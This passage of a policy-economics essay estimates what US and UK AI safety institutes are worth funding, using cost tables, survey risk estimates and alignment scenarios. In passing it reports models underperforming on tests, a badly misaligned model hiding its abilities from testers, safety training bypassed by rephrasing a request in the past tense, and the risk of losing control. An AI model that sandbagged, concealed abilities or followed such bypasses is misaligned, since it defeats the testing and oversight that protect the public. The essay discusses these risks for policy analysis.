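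On these figures, the test is useful only when the prior chance of a flaw is between about 2% and 44%. Someone who is sure that models are safe, or sure that they are dangerous, would reasonably ignore the test given their beliefs.

The developer deciding whether to release an AI system may also bear only part of the harm it causes. A developer that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would face an expected cost of $94 million for releasing the system after an alarm, against $300 million for holding it back, and would release it. The test would then be worthless unless a government could intervene. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a May and June 2026 survey by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

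Real tests are probably less accurate than the one in the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges current methods unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and in experiments some models have performed below their ability when tested. Underperformance lowers the share of flaws that tests catch. The false-alarm rate matters just as much to the calculation but gets less attention.

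Better methods exist for ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. The replies predicted how often the new model would misbehave after release, and the model suspected a test about as often as it did in real use. The method also worked with public chat data, so an institute could use it without a company's private logs. It suits common faults, though, because a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million.

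Besides releasing or delaying a new system, a developer can give it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind for a while. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this option and finds that it was the best choice in 80% to 95% of random draws across its simulated releases, and in 95% for the jump from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If that is right, a test used only to decide whether to go to defenders first would rarely change the decision. A test of how long the head start should last could matter more, since the best length for Mythos Preview varied from 9 to 15 of the model's rounds.

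Research can inform a budget by changing estimates of risk. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people with laboratory work in biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results, and their estimates moved closer together. They thought the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. A trial that could double a risk estimate is worth paying for if the estimate is near the level at which somebody would act, for example by requiring laboratories to screen orders for DNA.

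### Paying for staff before they are needed

Part of what an institute buys is the ability to respond later, when the government knows more. Economists call this option value.

Suppose ministers think there is a 30% chance that dangerous abilities are arriving quickly, and will learn within a year whether they are. If they are, a full team costing $84 million would prevent $400 million of harm in the second year. If not, it would prevent only $40 million. Building a full team from nothing takes more than a year, but a core team costing $28 million can grow into one in time for the second year. For simplicity, the example assumes that no team prevents any harm in the first year.

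| Plan | First year | Expected second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core team, expanded only if needed | –$28m | +$95m | +$67m |
| Full team, kept whatever happens | –$84m | +$64m | –$20m |
| Full team, closed if not needed | –$84m | +$95m | +$11m |

The core team is the better choice because it keeps the good outcome possible at a third of the cost. This advantage depends on the danger arriving before the government could otherwise hire a team.

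Recent events suggest that it does. The Institute for Progress reports that when Anthropic released Mythos, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends American infrastructure still had no access to the model. According to The Straits Times, governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

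The option to expand an institute is worth little to a government that can't use it. A US center funded by stopgap laws usually can't start new work, so its core team might have to wait for Congress when it needed to grow. Britain's science department, by contrast, can move research money between programmes during the year. A government can also lose the ability it paid for if staff leave for better pay.

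### How likely the losses are

Published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster come from asking people, since there is no record of past disasters to count. These estimates also measure different things.

| Event | Who estimated it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI event causing 50 deaths or $100bn of damage, by 2050 | Experts, superforecasters, public | 62%, 70%, 35% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | Experts, if AI progress is slow or rapid | 1% or 5% |
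| The same, by 2100 | Experts, if slow or rapid | 2% or 10% |
| Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000, per year | Experts on biosecurity and biology | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with certain AI abilities |
| Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks, 2025–2030 | AI experts | 21%, or 12% with mitigations |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe, by 2100 | Worried and sceptical groups | 20% and 0.12% |

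The top three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The first is hard to convert into money, although it looks like the most useful for a budget. Fifty American deaths are worth $710 million at the official value per life, so a qualifying event could be 140 times smaller than a $100 billion loss.

The same survey covers cybercrime, a more ordinary loss that might matter more. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Preventing 0.9% of the $24 billion difference would save $216 million that year, more than twice the budget. But 0.9% is a generous estimate here, because respondents mostly blamed deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, while the institutes' cyber tests mainly measure break-ins to networks.

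The epidemic figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 specialists and 22 leading general forecasters. The jump to 1.5% assumes that AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Respondents put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also stopped people from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

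If the 100,000 deaths were spread evenly over the world, about 4,100 would be American, a loss valued at $58 billion. The fall of 0.85 points from the safeguards would then save the United States about $500 million a year. To justify its cost, an $84 million center would need to be responsible for 17% of that fall, or 0.7% if every death were counted at the American value. Institutes test safeguards, but legislators would have to pass the screening rule.

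The 21% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and showed them each other's reasoning between rounds. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or an equally grave harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy. A million American deaths are valued at $14.2 trillion, so this threshold again mixes very different losses, as the study acknowledges. It also warns that its figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that the experts may have assumed different mitigations.

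Even so, the gap between 21% and 12% gives a rough ceiling for what sensible policy might achieve. Nine percentage points of a $100 billion loss is $9 billion over five years. An institute would cost $420 million over the same period, so to break even it would have to provide nearly 5% of the benefit of all the mitigations together.

The widest disagreement is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The worried group's estimate was 167 times the sceptical group's. Track records don't show who is right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the same institute, found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

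The gap between the sceptics and the worried group matters less to this decision than its size suggests. Spread over 75 years, the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.016% a decade. If an existential catastrophe meant the death of everyone in the United States, the expected loss would be about $770 billion a decade, and an institute that removed 0.11% of the risk would repay $840 million. For the worried group, removing 0.0006% would be enough. Both groups would fund an institute that removed 0.9% of the risk. To refuse, a sceptic has to argue that the institute would remove less than 0.11% of the extinction risk, which is a reasonable argument.

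### Easy, middling and hard alignment

Supporters sometimes claim that an institute pays for itself however hard alignment turns out to be. The model can test this claim, though its inputs are again illustrative.

We assume that misuse has the same expected loss in every case, $50 billion a decade, because criminals can exploit an obedient model as easily as a disobedient one. We also assume that losing control of AI systems would cost $10 trillion, about a third of annual US GDP. This figure is far below the monetary value of mass deaths, which would otherwise determine the result in every case.

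| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from misuse | $450m | $450m | $450m |
| Chance of loss of control, per decade | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of that risk removed | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Saving from loss of control | $90m | $1,800m | $200m |
| Total saving | $540m | $2,250m | $650m |
| Return per dollar | $0.64 | $2.68 | $0.77 |

If alignment is easy, preventing misuse provides five sixths of the institute's benefit, so work on chemical and cyber attacks matters most and research on deceptive models matters little. The institute is most valuable if alignment is moderately hard, when the danger is real and developers know how to fix the problems testers find.

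In the hard case the risk is five times larger, but discovery falls from 0.3 to 0.1, because a badly misaligned model may hide its abilities, and effect falls from 0.3 to 0.02, because nobody knows how to fix the problem. Warnings could still help if they persuaded ministers to stop development. If stopping worked as well as an ordinary repair but ministers acted on only one finding in twenty, the institute would save $375 million from loss of control, bringing its total savings to $825 million, just short of the cost.

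The hard case also leaves the least room for error. If a clean test result encouraged companies to go faster and raised the chance of disaster from 10% to 10.01%, expected harm would rise by $1 billion, more than the institute saved.

The claim is false on these numbers, since the budget pays for itself in one case out of three. Whether the claim holds depends on the size of the misuse loss. If that loss doubles to $100 billion a decade, the claim becomes true, because the $900 million saved from misuse alone then covers the cost whatever happens with alignment.

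The budget can be worth paying even if it doesn't pay for itself in every case. If the easy, middling and hard cases each have a one-in-three chance, the average saving is about $1,150 million, or $1.37 for each dollar spent. If the easy and hard cases are equally likely, the budget pays for itself on average as long as the middling case has at least about a 15% chance.

### How high the hurdle should be

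Breaking even is a low standard if the money could do more good elsewhere. The British science department estimates that each pound of civil public research brings £8 of net benefits in the long run. To match that, an institute would have to return £9 for every £1, if "net" means after subtracting the pound spent. The UK institute would then have to cut the risk of a pandemic like Covid by 0.07 percentage points, up from 0.0077. In the model, a budget of $84 million a year would be worth paying only if the expected loss were at least $840 billion a decade, and even the middling alignment case would not meet that standard.

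DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) explains where the £8 comes from. On average, £100 million of public research raises private productivity by £40 million a year after six years, and the gain fades by 5% a year over a 60-year period. Discounted at 3.5% a year, those gains are worth roughly £3.90 per pound spent. Much of the rest comes from private research. Each public pound is thought to draw in £2 from business in the long run, and each pound businesses invest yields 20p a year to the firm and another 20p to the wider economy.

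DSIT doesn't apply the £8 figure to single programmes and warns particularly against using it in business cases. The figure describes a large and varied portfolio, in which a few great successes may make up for many failures. It also leaves out security benefits, and DSIT gives the AI Security Institute's work with developers as an example. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed thresholds for benefit-cost ratios and adds that a programme with a ratio below one is not automatically poor value.

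Those are good reasons not to demand £9, but ministers could still move the institute's £60 million to university grants, which come from the same budget. The institute therefore needs to beat what the next £60 million of ordinary research would produce, which may be well below the average if the best projects already have funding.

There is also a case for a lower hurdle when the loss is enormous. Research mostly makes a country richer in ordinary times, while an institute's benefits come when the country would otherwise be poor. With moderate risk aversion, avoiding a disaster that would halve consumption is worth nearly twice the expected loss, so the £9 hurdle would fall to about £4.50 for that disaster. It would hardly fall at all for a cyber attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover.

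### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

A critic can object that almost anything passes a test in which the loss is $4,800 trillion. Someone who wants $1 million for a project can say it has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, which would be worth $4.8 million to Americans alone. Nobody can disprove that estimate, and other applicants can make the same claim.

One reply is that governments routinely act on tiny risks. A road barrier might cut each driver's yearly risk of death by one in a million. If ten million drivers use the road, it saves about ten people a year, and the roads authority can check that it does. An institute that lowers the yearly chance of everyone's death by one in 57 million also saves six lives a year on average, yet in almost every possible future it saves nobody. An expected-loss calculation treats the two cases alike, but many people don't.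 That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the large number of drivers makes the barrier nearly certain to save lives, and the institute's benefit has no such certainty.

Another reply is that the danger can be large even if the institute's effect on it is small. On the estimates above, the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 1% to 5%, which is no smaller than risks that governments already insure against. An institute removes only a small share of that danger, but evidence about access, discovery and the other links can inform estimates of that share. An applicant who can't say how the project would work has no links to examine. The institute's case is therefore not pure invention, though the measurements are still missing.

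The objection is strongest against arguments that rely only on the size of the stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". The planner in its model would give up at least a tenth of consumption each year, which is at least $2 trillion for the United States. That conclusion would equally justify an institute costing $84 million, $840 million or $84 billion, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

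## Estimating what more money would buy

Legislators most often decide whether to add $10 million or £40 million to an institute's budget, and rarely whether to fund it fully or close it. An institute usually does its most useful work first, so each extra sum tends to achieve less than the one before. But an institute too small to test the models that matter might do little good until it grew, and then the extra money would do more good than the original budget.

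### The Institute for Progress costing

The Institute for Progress listed the tasks that the Trump administration had given the US center, mostly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It grouped them into four kinds of work and estimated the staff each would need. It put the cost at $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million for an equipped one. The center had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, but without the loan that ended in 2026, the starting point for 2027 is closer to $10 million.

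The think tank estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs. The table shows how the cost of the equipped center reaches $84 million. The think tank published the costs of the four kinds of work and the percentages, and the other figures are calculated from those.

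| Item | Yearly cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7m | 36 |
| Overhead, 10% of pay | $6.5m | |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of pay and overhead | $7.1m | |
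| Computing, 8% of pay and overhead | $5.7m | |
| Total | $84.0m | 184 |

Each employee costs about $456,000 with everything included. At that rate, $15 million pays for 33 people and $26 million for 57. The administration's 2027 request works out at about $470,000 a post, which is close to this estimate.

| Work | Limited center | Equipped center |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Core tests of new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyber attacks, propaganda and hidden backdoors | A wider set of tests, run more often |
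| Outside research | No joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and no hackathons | A small team for both |
| Foreign AI | Basic research on competitors' progress | Helps intelligence agencies decide what to collect |
| Reports of AI-enabled attacks | Almost no part in a planned warning network for banks, utilities and similar companies | Helps to set up the network and analyses its reports |
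| Standards | Meetings twice a year and a small team at international bodies | Teams large enough to lead, and to add AI incidents to industry standards |

The limited version already includes most of the work that resembles insurance. The extra $58 million a year pays partly for more thorough testing and partly for aims such as American influence over international standards, which may be worthwhile but have little to do with preventing a disaster. The administration's 2027 request of $27–28 million would roughly pay for the limited center. The think tank objects that officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

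### How far to trust the $84 million

The Institute for Progress is campaigning for a larger center, and it chose comparisons that make $84 million look small, such as the price of one F-35 fighter. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organizations. They know the work well, but some of them could win contracts from a larger center. The think tank calls its staffing estimates conservative and says that work on backdoors and on resistance to attack could grow much further before returns fell, but it doesn't say how much further.

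The $5.7 million computing budget looks too low. At $2 an hour each, it would rent about 325 advanced chips for a year. But the center also has to pay to use companies' models, which is expensive for long tasks. In the earlier example, testing ten models a year on 50 tasks of 40 hours each would cost $1.9 million at the price of UK AISI's fastest Astra run. Three such programmes, for cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, would use up the whole computing budget and leave nothing for research.

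The think tank also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so that the people who build tests can later switch to running them. The cyber tests have not lasted that long. Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated company network, lasted only one generation of OpenAI's models. If half of the 70 test builders had to keep building tests, and the center had to hire 35 more people to run tests in their place, the yearly cost would rise by $16 million.

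Pay is the largest uncertainty. At $500,000 a person instead of $350,000, the same team of 184 would cost $119 million instead of $84 million, and $84 million would pay for only 129 people. The think tank admits that its flat rate is too low for senior researchers, though it is also too high for administrators.

The $84 million estimate could also be too high. The think tank gives a ratio of six to ten technical staff for each support worker, which implies 15 to 25 support staff rather than 36, and a total of $74–79 million, though leadership posts may account for the difference. In June 2026, Trump's executive order also gave classified cyber testing to other agencies, so the center may no longer need to do all the work included in the estimate.

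### A center with its own secure computers

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a different kind of center, CAISI+, in a memo from about mid-2025. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. With 80 to 150 technical staff, its annual running cost per technical employee would be between about $840,000 and $1 million. The equipped center's would be about $570,000 if all 148 people in its four kinds of work count as technical.

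Security probably accounts for much of the difference. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. A centre that held the weights would have to protect them from foreign intelligence services, and the memo argues that neither today's data centres nor the AI companies can do this. It therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and built to the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The facility might need only modest computing power. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, which would cost about $2–9 million a year to rent at ordinary prices.

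Such a facility would be worth paying for if the most informative tests required the weights, but UK AISI found weaknesses in several American models without, as far as is publicly known, holding copies of them. A government could also wait to see whether the need arose, but the building would then take a long time. The memo puts the start of construction 12 to 18 months into the programme and full capacity later still. Congress has not provided the money, and a center funded in 2027 could not expect full capacity before the second half of 2028. The cheaper way to keep the option open is the memo's interim suggestion of borrowing classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

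The $84 million estimate, the memo's range and Representative Jay Obernolte's "closer to $100 million" are similar but not independent. The Institute for Progress checked its staffing against UK AISI's, and the Federation of American Scientists listed UK AISI's founding £100 million for context. The agreement between the estimates mostly shows that people in Washington want an institute the size of the British one.

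### What $10 million and £120 million buy

$10 million pays for 28 technical staff for a year at $350,000 each. Once overhead, contracts and computing are included, it supports 22 people, about 18 of them doing the center's main work and the rest supporting them. At the Federation of American Scientists' rates, $10 million covers only 10 to 12 technical staff, plus the running costs of their secure building.

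HM Treasury hasn't divided UK AISI's extra £120 million among testing, research and technical standards. At the American rate of $456,000 (about £343,000) per person per year, the money would pay for 117 people for three years or 175 for two. British pay is lower. If employing someone cost £150,000 a year, and other costs were in the same proportion to employment costs as in the American figure, the total would be £195,000 per person per year. The £120 million would then pay for 205 people for three years.

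Standards would probably take a small share of the money. A team of 29 people, as in the American costing, would cost £5.7 million a year at the lower rate, or 14% of £40 million. Most of the money must therefore be for testing and research, unless UK AISI gives much of it out as grants.

Suppose 15 people spent five months building a simulated network, the time Zero Energy took. Their time would cost about £1.2 million, so £40 million a year could pay for 33 such networks. The first few would be valuable because they could include things Zero Energy lacked, such as cloud services and human defenders. UK AISI would learn much less from the thirtieth, and it couldn't find enough engineers to build it.

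### Why returns fall

Even with enough good staff, each added testing team finds fewer new problems than the last. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and the teams search independently. The chance that at least one finds it is 51% with two teams, 66% with three and 76% with four. The gain from each new team falls from 30 percentage points to 21, 15 and 10. Real teams use similar methods and miss similar things, so the gains probably fall faster than that.

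The five-link model gives a rough estimate of how many more dangerous flaws the US center would have to find to justify a larger budget. If a $1 trillion loss has a 5% chance of happening in a decade, each percentage point added to the share of dangerous flaws found saves an expected $15 million over ten years. Raising the budget from $15 million a year to $26 million costs $110 million over the decade, so it pays for itself if testers find about 7 more of every 100 dangerous flaws. Raising it again to $84 million a year costs another $580 million, and testers would have to find about 39 more on top of those 7. If the expected loss were twice as large, the required increases would fall to about 4 and 19.

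The gap is smaller than the calculation suggests if a larger center also gets companies and agencies to act on more of its findings. Part of the extra $58 million would pay for that work, but the calculation counts no benefit from it. Even so, the limited center's budget is much easier to justify.

### How fast an institute can grow

Obernolte withdrew his amendment to authorize $100 million a year for the center because nobody could yet know how much it needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill reached the House floor. A procedural rule may also have blocked the amendment. Transformer reports that bills could not authorize more for the center than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million.

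His uncertainty was reasonable, but it applied to $20 million too. When the right amount is unknown, Congress could raise the budget in stages and make each increase depend on whether the center had managed to hire staff.

Hiring is the first obstacle. Suppose a center with 33 people recruits four a month and loses 20% of its staff each year. It would have 71 people after one year and 101 after two, and would need six and a half years to reach its full size of 184. With eight recruits a month, it would get there in just over two years. At four a month, its staff would average 52 in the first year, and it could spend only about $24 million of an $84 million budget on them and their overheads. Even four a month would be fast for a body that, as ABC News reported in November, had lost staff and still had no permanent leader.

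Pay also limits what more money would buy. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text of Obernolte's bill, would let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, with salaries no higher than the vice president's, which is a little under $300,000. Senior researchers at the leading developers can earn several times that, including shares. With $20 million a year, the center would have about 44 employees and could hire a third of them on the special terms. With $84 million, it could hire only one in twelve that way. According to Roll Call, Obernolte also proposed lifting the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment as well because the right number wasn't clear.

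The short "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants would partly solve the pay problem, because people may accept a pay cut for two years that they wouldn't accept for ten. But security clearances make short tours expensive. If a clearance takes eight months, someone on a two-year tour can do only 16 months of classified work. At $350,000 a year, each year of cleared work costs about $525,000. The delay matters less for the center's unclassified tests, which new staff can start at once.

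These limits are a reason to spend some of any increase outside the institute's own payroll, at least at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center at the Commerce Department. Contractors run such laboratories, so they can hire faster and pay more than an agency can. The Institute for Progress suggests a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists support NIST. Congress would have to create it, and donations from companies whose models the institute tests would raise questions about the institute's independence.

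The administration could also move money within NIST, where the Institute for Progress says managers control much of the laboratory budget. That would take money from other research. The House's plans for 2027 would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, according to the agency's budget slides (NIST, 2026). Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would use about a tenth of what remained.

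### Better buys in the United States

For the US center, legal standing is probably worth more than any extra money. Obernolte's bill would require the White House to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and publish evaluations. In the five-link model, if this raised the chance that somebody acts on a finding from 40% to 50%, it would save $112 million over a decade, while two officials' time would cost about $9 million. The idea also has support on the right. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asks Congress to give the center a legal basis and more influence over other agencies.

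The bill is weaker than this makes it sound. It would give the center no power to regulate and would bar it from publishing information from a developer without that developer's consent. A president could still dismiss a director whose reports were unwelcome. If the White House was determined to ignore the center, a guaranteed role would change little.

Stronger powers could be worth much more than extra testing. In the earlier example, a test worth $109 million became worthless when the developer bore only a tenth of the harm. A power to stop the release would restore that value, but more testing would not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business group Leadership Now Project called for such a power and for compulsory reporting of AI incidents. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to expand incident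 reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes such bills more likely to advance, though Trump could veto them.

These powers add little to the government's budget because companies bear most of the cost. If the delay from a compulsory review cost Anthropic 1% of one month's revenue, it would lose $57 million, more than twice the limited center's yearly budget. The powers are the better value if developers would otherwise ignore serious findings. If developers already fix what testers show them, the powers would just add delay, and companies that now share information freely might share only what the law required.

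After legal standing, the best use of money is to raise the center's funding to about $26 million, an increase that is small enough for the center to absorb and would pay for the core tests. The next priority is a commitment to fund the center for several years. The Federation of American Scientists wants a five-year authorization, with a review by Congress's auditors after three years. Congress would also have to appropriate funds that the center could spend over several years. Obernolte's bill would authorize money through fiscal 2032, but the section creating the center would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill passed within the next few months, the section would expire before fiscal 2032 ended.

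Steady funding helps an institute keep staff. Suppose new staff take six months to become useful. If they stay five years on average, they do useful work for 90% of the time the institute pays for. If they leave after two and a half years because nobody can promise them a job, that falls to 80%. For a center with $28 million a year, raising the share from 80% to 90% is worth about as much as another $3.5 million a year. The gain is modest, and Congress would give up some freedom to cut a failing center, though the three-year review would limit that risk.

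Even a favoured programme can lack such a promise. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to speed up science with AI, was running on stopgap funding until 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

As long as the center can't hire or publish freely, grants to outside evaluators are a better buy than raising its funding from $26 million to $84 million. At AI Forge's rate of $1.5 million a year, a university team costs about the same as three of the center's employees. Outside teams can hire without federal pay limits, need no clearances for work on public information and can publish what they find. The center is the better choice when a test depends on secrets or when officials need the results within hours. Grants would achieve less if they only replaced money that private donors were about to give.

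The step to $84 million comes last. It would move up if the center quickly reached a staff of 57, kept them, and still had to turn away important models.

### Better buys in Britain

UK AISI already has a published budget to 2029/30, so promising it steady money would add little, except to settle which years the £120 million covers. Legal powers would also achieve less in Britain than in America, because American developers might obey their own government instead. A law requiring access to models before they went on sale in Britain would cost the Treasury little, but companies might respond by launching later there. The law would be much better value if the EU or the G20 adopted the same rule, because developers would then lose more business by avoiding it.

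The October 2026 Budget included programmes that compete more directly for the same money, such as the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, and the centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security reports that the National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million, and that the Budget put £154 million into cyber defences.

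To compare pandemics with cyberattacks, suppose Britain faces a 1% chance each year of a pandemic like Covid, costing £775 billion, and suffers one cyberattack every two years like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, costing £1.9 billion. Over five years, the expected losses are about £39 billion from pandemics and £4.75 billion from cyberattacks of that size.

| Use of the money | Cost | Share of the five-year loss it must prevent |
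|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | 0.26% of pandemic losses |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | 1.5% of cyber losses |
| Extra money for UK AISI | £120m | 2.5% of cyber losses |

On these loss estimates, the biosecurity lab has the easiest target to meet, partly because it could help against natural pandemics as well as engineered ones. Finding an outbreak sooner also makes it smaller, and reducing the size of a loss is self-insurance, which is worth paying extra for. But the lab doesn't exist yet. If it took two years to open, it would have three years of benefits and would need to prevent 0.43% of the loss. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) describes AI biosecurity as a very specific field that needs specialised technical talent, so the lab may compete with UK AISI for the same few people.

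The vulnerability centre looks for actual security holes in British systems, which UK AISI cannot do. The two depend on each other. If companies ignore most warnings, as the National Cyber Security Centre's experience suggests, the next pound should go to finding and closing holes. But if defenders are ready to act and don't know which kinds of attack AI will make possible next year, it is better spent on UK AISI's tests.

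Oddly, the package does little for outside evaluators. The government plans to develop a market for independent checks on AI systems, but techUK, which is a partner in the plan and so has an interest in its funding, points out that it has no dedicated funding line. A procurement scheme for new technology does now cover such work. If UK AISI spent a small part of its £120 million on paying outside groups to repeat its simpler tests, its own staff would have more time for work that needs secret knowledge or early access.

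The table understates UK AISI's value because it includes only cyber attacks. The institute also works on biological misuse and on the danger that people lose control of AI systems, which neither the lab nor the vulnerability centre was set up to prevent. Someone who thinks losing control is the largest danger should fund the institute first, while someone worried mainly about biological threats and cyber attacks should fund it after the other two.
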